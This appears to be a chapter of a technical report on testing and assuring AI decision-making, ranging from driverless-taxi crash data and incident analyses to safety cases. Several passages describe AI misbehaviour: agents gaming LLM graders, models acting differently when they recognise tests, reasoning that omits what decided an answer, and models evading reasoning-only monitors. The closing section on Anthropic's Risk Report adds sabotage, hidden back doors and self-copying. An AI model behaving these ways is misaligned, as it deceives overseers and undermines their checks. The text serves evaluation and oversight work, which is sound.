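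Faulty answer keys also distort other measures. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full task set with the corrected one, they found clearly higher success rates and better calibration on the corrected set. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and reports high confidence, but a faulty key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, as expected, because a faulty key can fail a correct agent every time. A simple precaution is to have people read a sample of failures, especially those that several strong models share, before attributing them to the agents.

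Leaked tasks, by contrast, raise scores. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of new tasks, but a fifth of the benchmark appeared in its training data and it answers those tasks correctly from memory. It will score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$. An agent with web access may also look up answers during the test. Corrêa and colleagues reduced the risk by generating new tasks, and ARC Prize keeps some of its games out of public view. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the restricted ones. Leakage could explain this gap, but the restricted games may simply be harder.

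When the grader is itself a language model, an agent can also learn to produce what the grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be very good at this. That is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it is still a reason to prefer a validator or a database comparison where possible, and to have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts elsewhere.

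### When a model recognises a test

Most of the reasoning in sections 5 and 6 depends on a policy acting the same way in a test as in use. A language model may act differently if it recognizes a test, and test scenarios often have telltale features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a customer who writes like a chatbot. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Current models are more capable and may do at least as well.

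An agent's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent might skip the identity check in 5% of real conversations but in only 1% of those it takes for tests. The measured rate would then be 1%, and more runs would make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%. Importance sampling can't correct the error either, because it adjusts for how often each situation occurs, and here the agent behaves differently in the same situation.

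Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test by changing only the cues that suggest one. They might run the same refund request once with placeholder names and once with realistic ones, or add a sentence that describes the conversation as a test. If violations become rarer when the cues are stronger, the benchmark understates how often they would occur in real use. If the rate doesn't change, that is evidence only about the cues the testers varied. Replaying requests from real customers avoids many artificial cues, but a simulator still has to produce the customer's later replies.

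### Are a model's stated reasons evidence?

Unlike the other learned policies in earlier sections, a language model can write an explanation before it acts. An investigator who treats this explanation as a record of how the model decided may be misled, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it mentions what determined the choice.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. They then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows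 that a plausible explanation can leave out the deciding factor.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model has considered than of what it hasn't. The mention of Sokoban in Gemini's reasoning was good evidence that it had recognised the puzzle behind the random strings, but the absence of any familiar puzzle's name was much weaker evidence that it had recognised none. Similarly, if an agent writes "the customer probably won't notice the extra charge", its testers have something to investigate, but the absence of such statements doesn't show that the agent behaved properly.

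Models' visible reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can do harder tasks than earlier models without visible reasoning and was generally harder to monitor at comparable settings. In some sabotage tests, the new models evaded monitors that read only their reasoning more often than earlier models had, but they rarely evaded monitors that saw the full run, including the actions.

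A stated reason is more useful as a prediction that testers can check. Suppose an agent refuses a refund and explains that the ticket is non-refundable. The testers rerun the conversation with a refundable ticket, changing nothing else. If the agent still refuses, the ticket type did not decide the matter. If it now grants the refund, the explanation has passed one test, and the testers can then change details it did not mention, such as the customer's name or the length of the complaint. This applies the metamorphic testing of section 5 to explanations. Since the same agent may decide differently on identical inputs, testers need to repeat each version several times before drawing conclusions from a change.

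## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from models, simulators, recordings and staged tasks. A system in service meets each situation as often as it really occurs, so researchers don't have to guess these frequencies, which the simulated failure rates in section 6 depended on. But they can't rerun a street accident with a different policy, and serious accidents are rare. Driverless taxis have the largest public record, so they best show what can be learned from field data.

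### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo paid for this analysis, but the crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data.

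The 95% figure compares about three serious crashes with the 58 that the human rate would predict. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the human rate is right. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

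The best check from outside the company is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The researchers started with 977 incidents that all driverless-car companies reported between 2021 and 2024. Many were too trivial for a human driver to have reported to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

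| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

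The total is convincing, but the data for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with rates anywhere from far below to far above those of human drivers. Waymo's larger count is more informative. It includes 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in the IIHS data the Waymo was usually the car in front. The driver behind is normally held responsible, but a car that brakes for a phantom object, as in section 2, also helps cause the collision. Crash counts don't show whether the braking was sensible.

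### Which human drivers?

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. If they crashed half as often as the average driver, the IIHS ratio of 0.32 would become 0.64, with an upper limit of 0.80, and Waymo would still do better than these drivers, but by a much smaller margin.

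Another approach uses insurance claims, which don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

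The choice of area matters more than the age of the cars. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure, calculated by Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and adjusts its benchmark to include them. The same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.87. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this adjustment makes the two sources match almost exactly, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. The most likely explanation is that the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most.

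With a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and 71% instead of 82% across all cities. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. But eleven percentage points of the overall reduction depend on the weighting used for San Francisco, and readers can't tell that from the headline figure alone.

Mismatched units can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so it needs the second rate for the comparison. Using the first would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

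### Miles that say little

Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo has begun to drive but has too few miles for a statistical comparison. Its cities also get hardly any snow. The results therefore apply to mostly dry city streets. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is about as large, so empty cars can't be the main reason for the lower injury figures.

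Waymo also pools data from all its software releases. More than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the total mostly reflects fairly recent software, but a bad release that ran for a few weeks would hardly change it.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Even 271 million miles would produce only about six at the human rate, and Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately.

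Crash rates measure the whole system, including sensors, decisions, brakes and the people who supervise the fleet. To learn about the decision-making component, engineers need to study individual cases. Investigators can often reconstruct what was in the car's belief state, what the car did next and what happened.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

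The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. The software then repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle and as something else. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it treated her as a new object after every change and discarded her earlier positions. When it classified her as unknown, it treated her as stationary.

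Losing those positions made prediction impossible. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the side of a car's path, and 4.5 metres a second later. From these two readings, software can predict that the person will reach the path in another three seconds. If it deletes the first reading when the label changes, it has a position but no speed, so it can't predict that the car needs to slow down.

The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately, because Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, to prevent needless violent manoeuvres. Braking began about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Braking at 8 m/s² during the delay would have slowed the car by 8 m/s (18 mph). Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the test sensors. The human operator, who was supposed to step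 in, was looking at a phone.

The fault began in perception, but better labels would not have fixed everything. The delay was a bad decision rule even with a correct belief state, because it applied after the system had detected an imminent collision. The engineers had also specified the system without allowing for pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings.

Evidence that is much easier to obtain could have exposed each of these faults. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that hazard identification would surely have revealed the unsuitable object categories. A metamorphic test (section 5) could have changed an object's label halfway through its movement and checked that the predicted path stayed the same. A written requirement to brake within 0.2 seconds of predicting an unavoidable collision would have exposed the delay,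 because the system would have violated it in every emergency test.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

According to the recall notice that NHTSA published, a Cruise car would either stay where it was or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the collision the notice describes, the software misclassified the impact as a side impact and so selected the pull-over.

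Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found no fault in the sensors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It also misidentified the car's lane. The car was already next to the kerb and did not need to move over.

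The crash was a failure of decision-making as well as perception. Pulling over was a sensible response to the light knock on the side recorded in the belief state, but the decision rule ignored how unreliable that information was. A person had been in front of the car a moment earlier, and there was no evidence that she had left. Suppose that driving over someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. Moving off is then right only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000, and no perception system that has just lost track of a pedestrian can justify that much confidence.

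The decision table in section 2 would have needed another row for the case where a person is under the car, the belief state contains nobody, and the choice is "pull over". A simulated test could then have removed the pedestrian from the belief state after impact. A shield would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same belief state as the policy.

Field evidence has a general weakness because regulators often depend on the company to tell them what happened, as the aftermath of this incident showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the incident.

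### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

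NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature predated the release but had never caused this behaviour before.

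The prediction component wrongly indicated that the car was in the bus's way. But the recall notice describes the repair as a change of priority, so that staying put for a school bus outranks getting out of its way. Changing the priority was the better repair because a car can really be in a bus's way while children are crossing, and it still has to wait. The fault was therefore mainly in the specification, which ranked two requirements in the wrong order.

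The parcel robot in section 4 had the same kind of fault. Its rule about standing still for too long overrode its rule about objects, and a model checker found the fault by trying eight combinations of beliefs. A check that combined "stop arm out" with "blocking a priority vehicle" could have found the car's ordering error before the August release made it matter. The car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped, because the mistake came afterwards.

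The fault caused no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed it. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles with the faulty software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the faulty software, updated all its cars by 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

The problem recurred after the earlier repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary. The car's decision followed from a person's wrong answer, which neither the earlier repair nor any test of the software without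 the assistant would have addressed. Trials in which assistants answer such questions under normal time pressure could have measured their error rate. A stricter rule could also have kept the car from proceeding on a single answer when a stop arm might still be out.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which shows that average human behaviour can be a very low standard. Waymo considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

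In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair to 2,895 Waymo vehicles was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. That record is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the car and pursue the case, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

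### Construction zones and other recent cases

A similar pattern appeared on freeways in April and May 2026, when Waymos drove into closed construction zones. On 18 May, seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area by passing between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly ranking other freeway hazards above the construction zone "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a fault in the decision and the second in perception. The repair addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone, which is a sensible response to uncertainty.

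All the cars had the new software by 29 June. But in November, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site, and it has also paused freeway driving in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, for closed lanes and for junctions where people direct the traffic.

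The seven cars of 18 May cannot be treated as seven independent trials, because Waymos run the same policy and tend to make the same mistake. Human drivers who reach a line of cones decide more or less separately. Formulas for independent trials, like those in section 6, give intervals that are too narrow when errors are correlated in this way.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a place so close to a school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The car may have reacted perfectly once the child was in view and still have been going too fast. The 0.25 m/s limit for parcel robots near blind corners, in section 2, also governs a decision made before any danger is visible.

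### Monitoring after release

The school-bus fault injured nobody, so only a record of broken rules could reveal it. A monitoring program can check every drive against the formulas in section 2 and log each violation. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. Its safety committee approved a repair on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

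How quickly a team can spot a problem in a log depends on the normal rate of violations. Suppose a fleet usually breaks some rule twice a week. It will break it four or more times by chance in about one week in seven, so four violations in a week are no reason for alarm. Seven or more would happen by chance in only one week in 220. But a team that watches 100 such rules with a threshold of seven will still get a false alarm about every two weeks, and someone has to look into each one.

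The car's errors also carry over into its logs. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, a monitor that uses the car's own belief state will record a normal drive. Independent observers are valuable because they can catch such errors. In Austin, school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the school district documented 19 violations.

**Near misses**, like the minor collisions in section 6, are common enough to measure quickly, but their link to serious harm is an assumption. A monitor might count each time the car brakes hard or the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A car that passes a school bus at low speed with no child in its path has done something dangerous, but neither count would include it.

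Detectors of unfamiliar inputs flag situations unlike the training data, where a policy may be unreliable. The simplest kind measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the training average. If a robot's stopping distance averaged 0.50 metres in training, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, a one-metre stop on a wet floor is ten standard deviations above the average, and the robot can slow down or call for help.

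Such alarms are hard to use because the events they are meant to catch are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary moments. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. A detector might well have flagged a pair of legs beside a Cruise car that had just been in a collision. It would probably have missed the school buses, because a stopped school bus is a familiar sight and the error was in how the car responded.

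Outsiders have much less data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current American data aren't enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also consider their own method, reading every crash description by hand, unsustainable as fleets grow. Official investigations are even slower. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and by then the cars will have had many new software releases.

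### Re-testing after an update

The August 2025 release changed the software's prediction component and caused a failure in the component that decides whether to stay or go. The advice in section 1 to re-test after every change therefore applies even when the decision-making component has not changed. Regular tests should include each field incident and variations on it, because a repair may fix only the exact case that engineers replay.

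Replays have the limits described in section 7, so engineers need a simulator once the new software departs from the recording.

Releasing an update to a few cars first is useful, but it catches only frequent faults. The school-bus fault led to 12 known citations in roughly 16 million miles. If Waymo had given the update to 1% of its fleet for a week, those cars would have driven about 20,000 miles, with a 1.5% chance of any citation. Staged encounters are far more efficient. If the fault appears in 5% of stops for a school bus, 100 varied stops on a test track or in a good simulator have a 99.4% chance of revealing it.

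Field data can then show fairly quickly whether a repair has worked. During the faulty period there were about 1.7 citations a week, so if nothing had changed, the probability of two weeks without one would have been only about 4%. This assumes that the cars keep meeting school buses at the same rate. Two weeks without a citation over Christmas, when schools are closed, would not be evidence that the repair had worked, so a team should count encounters with buses rather than weeks.

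## Combining the evidence in a safety case

After analysing and testing a decision-making component, a team may have a hazard list, a proof about braking, several thousand trials and some months of driving logs. These pieces of evidence concern different questions and depend on different assumptions, so the team can't just add them up. A safety case arranges them into an argument that lets a reviewer see which results support each claim and which claims have no support.

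### From the top claim to a single requirement

The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues provides templates for a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that connects claims to narrower claims and finally to evidence. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.

Developers split the safety argument into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. A parcel robot, for example, is outside its domain when a technician steers it by hand, or when it rolls through an open fire door into the car park. For unplanned departures like the second, developers have to show that the robot recognises the boundary and has a strategy for keeping the risk low until it is back inside. This is hard to show for a learned policy, which may never have met such conditions in training or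 testing.

Inside the domain, the robot counts as sufficiently safe if its developers have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. To show this, they write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave to avoid the hazards, and then argue that the design satisfies it. They repeat the argument at each level of the design, such as the whole robot and then its decision-making software. At every level, each requirement needs direct evidence, a breakdown into narrower requirements at the next level, or both. The developers must also show that the design has not introduced new hazards, such as parcels falling off when a shield brakes too sharply. SACE does not cover individual components, but AMLAS-RL (section 6) covers the trained policy.

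An argument of this shape can be complete on paper and still be wrong. For example, the team may have dealt with every hazard on its list, but the list may omit half of the hazards. Hawkins and colleagues therefore mark assurance claim points in the diagram, where the team must argue separately that the material deserves confidence. The hazard list and the description of the operating domain each have one. For test results, the team must show that the evidence is appropriate to the claim and trustworthy. Many of the SACE templates are for these supporting arguments, because uncertainty is a large part of the problem with autonomous systems.

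The guidance covers only work done before release. The safety case has to remain true afterwards, so developers need a separate process for revising it as field data arrive.

### A small argument with three kinds of evidence

Suppose the parcel robot must stop before touching any static object on its path, and its makers claim that it fails to do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. They use the shield from section 4, which brakes when the clear distance ahead falls below 0.6 metres. Their argument has three parts:

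| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if it has detected the object and its brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | Proof about the shield and the robot's motion | The running program may differ from the one in the proof |
| The robot detects the object in time | 6,000 test encounters with no late or missed detection | Weakest link: the test objects were boxes, chairs and bins, with no glass |
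| The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | 20,000 stops logged by robots in service, none of them weaker | The robots did not run while floors were wet |

If the proof is right, the robot can touch an object only after a late detection or weak braking. The proof gives no failure rate, but it means the team only has to bound the rates of these two failures. By the zero-failure rule in section 6, the tests put the rate of late detections below 1 in 2,000, and the logs put the rate of weak braking below about 1 in 6,700. The sum is about 1 in 1,500, which is within the limit. Each figure has 95% confidence, so the team can be only 90% confident that both are right. The logs can come from robots with older software because the brakes are the same.

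One poorly supported assumption can invalidate the whole calculation. If 2% of the objects in real offices are glass and the robot misses one glass object in ten, it will hit something in 1 of every 500 encounters, which is twice the permitted rate. Neither the proof nor the braking logs can reveal this, because both cover only objects the robot has detected. More tests with boxes would make the argument look stronger without addressing the problem. About 170 encounters with glass without a miss would support a total collision rate within the limit. The team would also need evidence for the 2% figure, perhaps from a survey of the buildings.

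Setting out the argument also shows which tests to repeat after an update. A new camera network invalidates the detection tests but not the braking logs. Retraining the policy leaves the proof intact, but a policy that takes corners more tightly may meet objects at shorter range than the tests covered. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a tool that automates part of this by regenerating the argument whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes, using a nuclear inspection robot as the example. Such a tool can keep the documents consistent with the proofs, but an engineer still has to judge whether earlier trials apply to the retrained policy.

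### Uncertainty about the argument itself

Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly set out principles for conventional safety-critical software in 2013. Engineers should define requirements that address the software's contribution to each hazard, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down, and show that the software satisfies them. They should also find and deal with any hazardous behaviour the software introduces. The greater the risk, the more confident they should be that they have done all of this.

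Learned policies cause problems for each of these. The stopped-bus failure in section 9 came from a badly ordered requirement, and a reward of −20 for a collision does not capture the intent of "do not hit people". The York delivery vehicle's trials left it unclear whether the vehicle met its 60% target. When search methods find almost entirely different failures, there is little reason to think that they have found every failure. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) argues that such systems will not reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones until developers close these gaps in assurance.

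Burton and colleagues look for the causes in assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an argument and its evidence justify the claim. In the example above, this includes the possibility that nobody thought of glass. Assurance uncertainty differs from the system's own uncertainty, such as a robot's 60% confidence that it sees a chair, and from the statistical uncertainty of a trial, which shrinks as the trial gets longer.

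It matters most when the claimed risk is very small. Let $p$ be the risk if the argument is sound, $q$ the risk if it is flawed, and $f$ the probability of a flaw. Then

$$\text{risk} = (1-f)\,p + f\,q.$$

If the risk of a disaster is estimated at one in a million, but the argument for that estimate has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would make the risk one in 1,000, the overall risk is about eleven in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Halving the one-in-a-million estimate with more testing would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw with an independent review would nearly halve it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about catastrophic risks in 2010.

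Burton and colleagues propose a framework that combines several extensions to conventional methods, but they expect it to narrow the gaps only somewhat. That limited ambition seems right, because no method can establish that nothing else is missing, even if a team can test on glass once somebody has thought of it.

### Standards and guidebooks for decision logic

Several documents tell developers what such an argument should contain. They differ in how much attention they give to decisions, and none of these four is legally binding in itself:

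| Document | Scope | What it involves for decision logic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-RL | Physical systems controlled by trained policies | A safety case for the policy, from development to deployment | Research framework |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for each AI component, and an argument that its errors leave an acceptable risk | Voluntary specification |
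| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Autonomous products, especially vehicles | A safety case that covers planning and prediction as well as perception | Voluntary standard |
| US Defense Department guidebook (2025) | Military autonomous systems in development | Tests that let engineers examine how the system reaches its decisions | Advice to test teams |

SAFE-RL is the only one of these frameworks designed specifically for reinforcement learning. Its developers demonstrated it on three small-drone applications. This is evidence that a team can build such a safety case for a real use, but not that the resulting drones crash less often than others. The developers chose the applications themselves, so another team might find the framework harder to use.

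ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two vehicle standards from section 2, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. It covers trained planners as well as pedestrian detectors, but much of its advice is about collecting and checking data sets, which suits detectors better. A policy trained in a simulator generates its own data during training, so the reviewer needs to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

UL 4600, whose drafting Philip Koopman led, lets developers choose their methods and sets no pass mark for driving. It consists largely of prompts about hazards and evidence. The safety case must address each prompt or explain why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor checks the result. Developers must also choose indicators that show after release whether the argument still holds. For the parcel robot, one might be the number of contacts with objects that were absent from its belief state. Such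 monitoring suits decision-making components well, because faults like the one with the school buses appear only in use. The standard's weakness is that two companies can meet it with very different levels of risk.

The Defense Department's guidebook focuses more on testing than on safety arguments. Because a bad decision can still lead to a good outcome, testers need records of what the system perceived and which options it considered. Unlike the guidebook, Directive 3000.09 is binding on the department's staff. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to undergo rigorous verification and validation, as well as realistic tests.

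A law or a contract can make voluntary documents binding. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, but the planned United Nations regulation on automated driving will require manufacturers to present a safety case in countries that apply it. A manufacturer that has followed those two documents will already have much of the material it needs.

### A risk argument for frontier models

AI companies have begun to publish similar arguments about language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its *Risk Report* in August 2026. Part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model with access to a company's systems might sabotage safety research, hide back doors in code or copy itself to outside computers. As with the robot, the worry is what the system will choose to do. But nobody can use random trials to measure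 how often a model makes these choices, because it might make them only when it expects to succeed.

Anthropic separates misalignment it has already observed from two kinds it might have missed. One kind would affect the model's behaviour almost everywhere, and the other would appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each is roughly

$$P(\text{misalignment}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}) \times \text{harm}.$$

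Anthropic considers widespread, severe misalignment very unlikely, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it exists. The safety argument for this kind of misalignment therefore depends mostly on the claim that it is absent.

That claim depends in turn on Claim 1 of the report, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which means that a model that tried to undermine Anthropic's oversight would probably leave signs. Several later claims use the absence of such signs as evidence, so they all lose much of their support if Claim 1 is false. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they may also recognise tests more often, a problem discussed in section 8.

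METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

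An argument from limited capability can be strong. A robot too light and slow to injure anyone needs no proof about its decisions, and a model that can't carry out a complicated sabotage poses no danger of that kind, whatever its aims. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement applies to the models of July 2026. A much more capable successor would need evidence about its safeguards or its aims, and they found that evidence inadequate.

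Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. Allowing such criticism to be published counts in Anthropic's favour, but the review would have been stronger with access to the underlying data.

In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent misbehaviour but weak evidence about rare or well-hidden misbehaviour, and it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether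 to release the model.

The safeguards that a safety case relies on also have to be running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its assessment of that risk. Any earlier safety case that relied on the classifier had an unsupported step, however well the classifier performed in tests.

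In November METR examined a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research more than people could manage. This time it had access to extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the reviewers' reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

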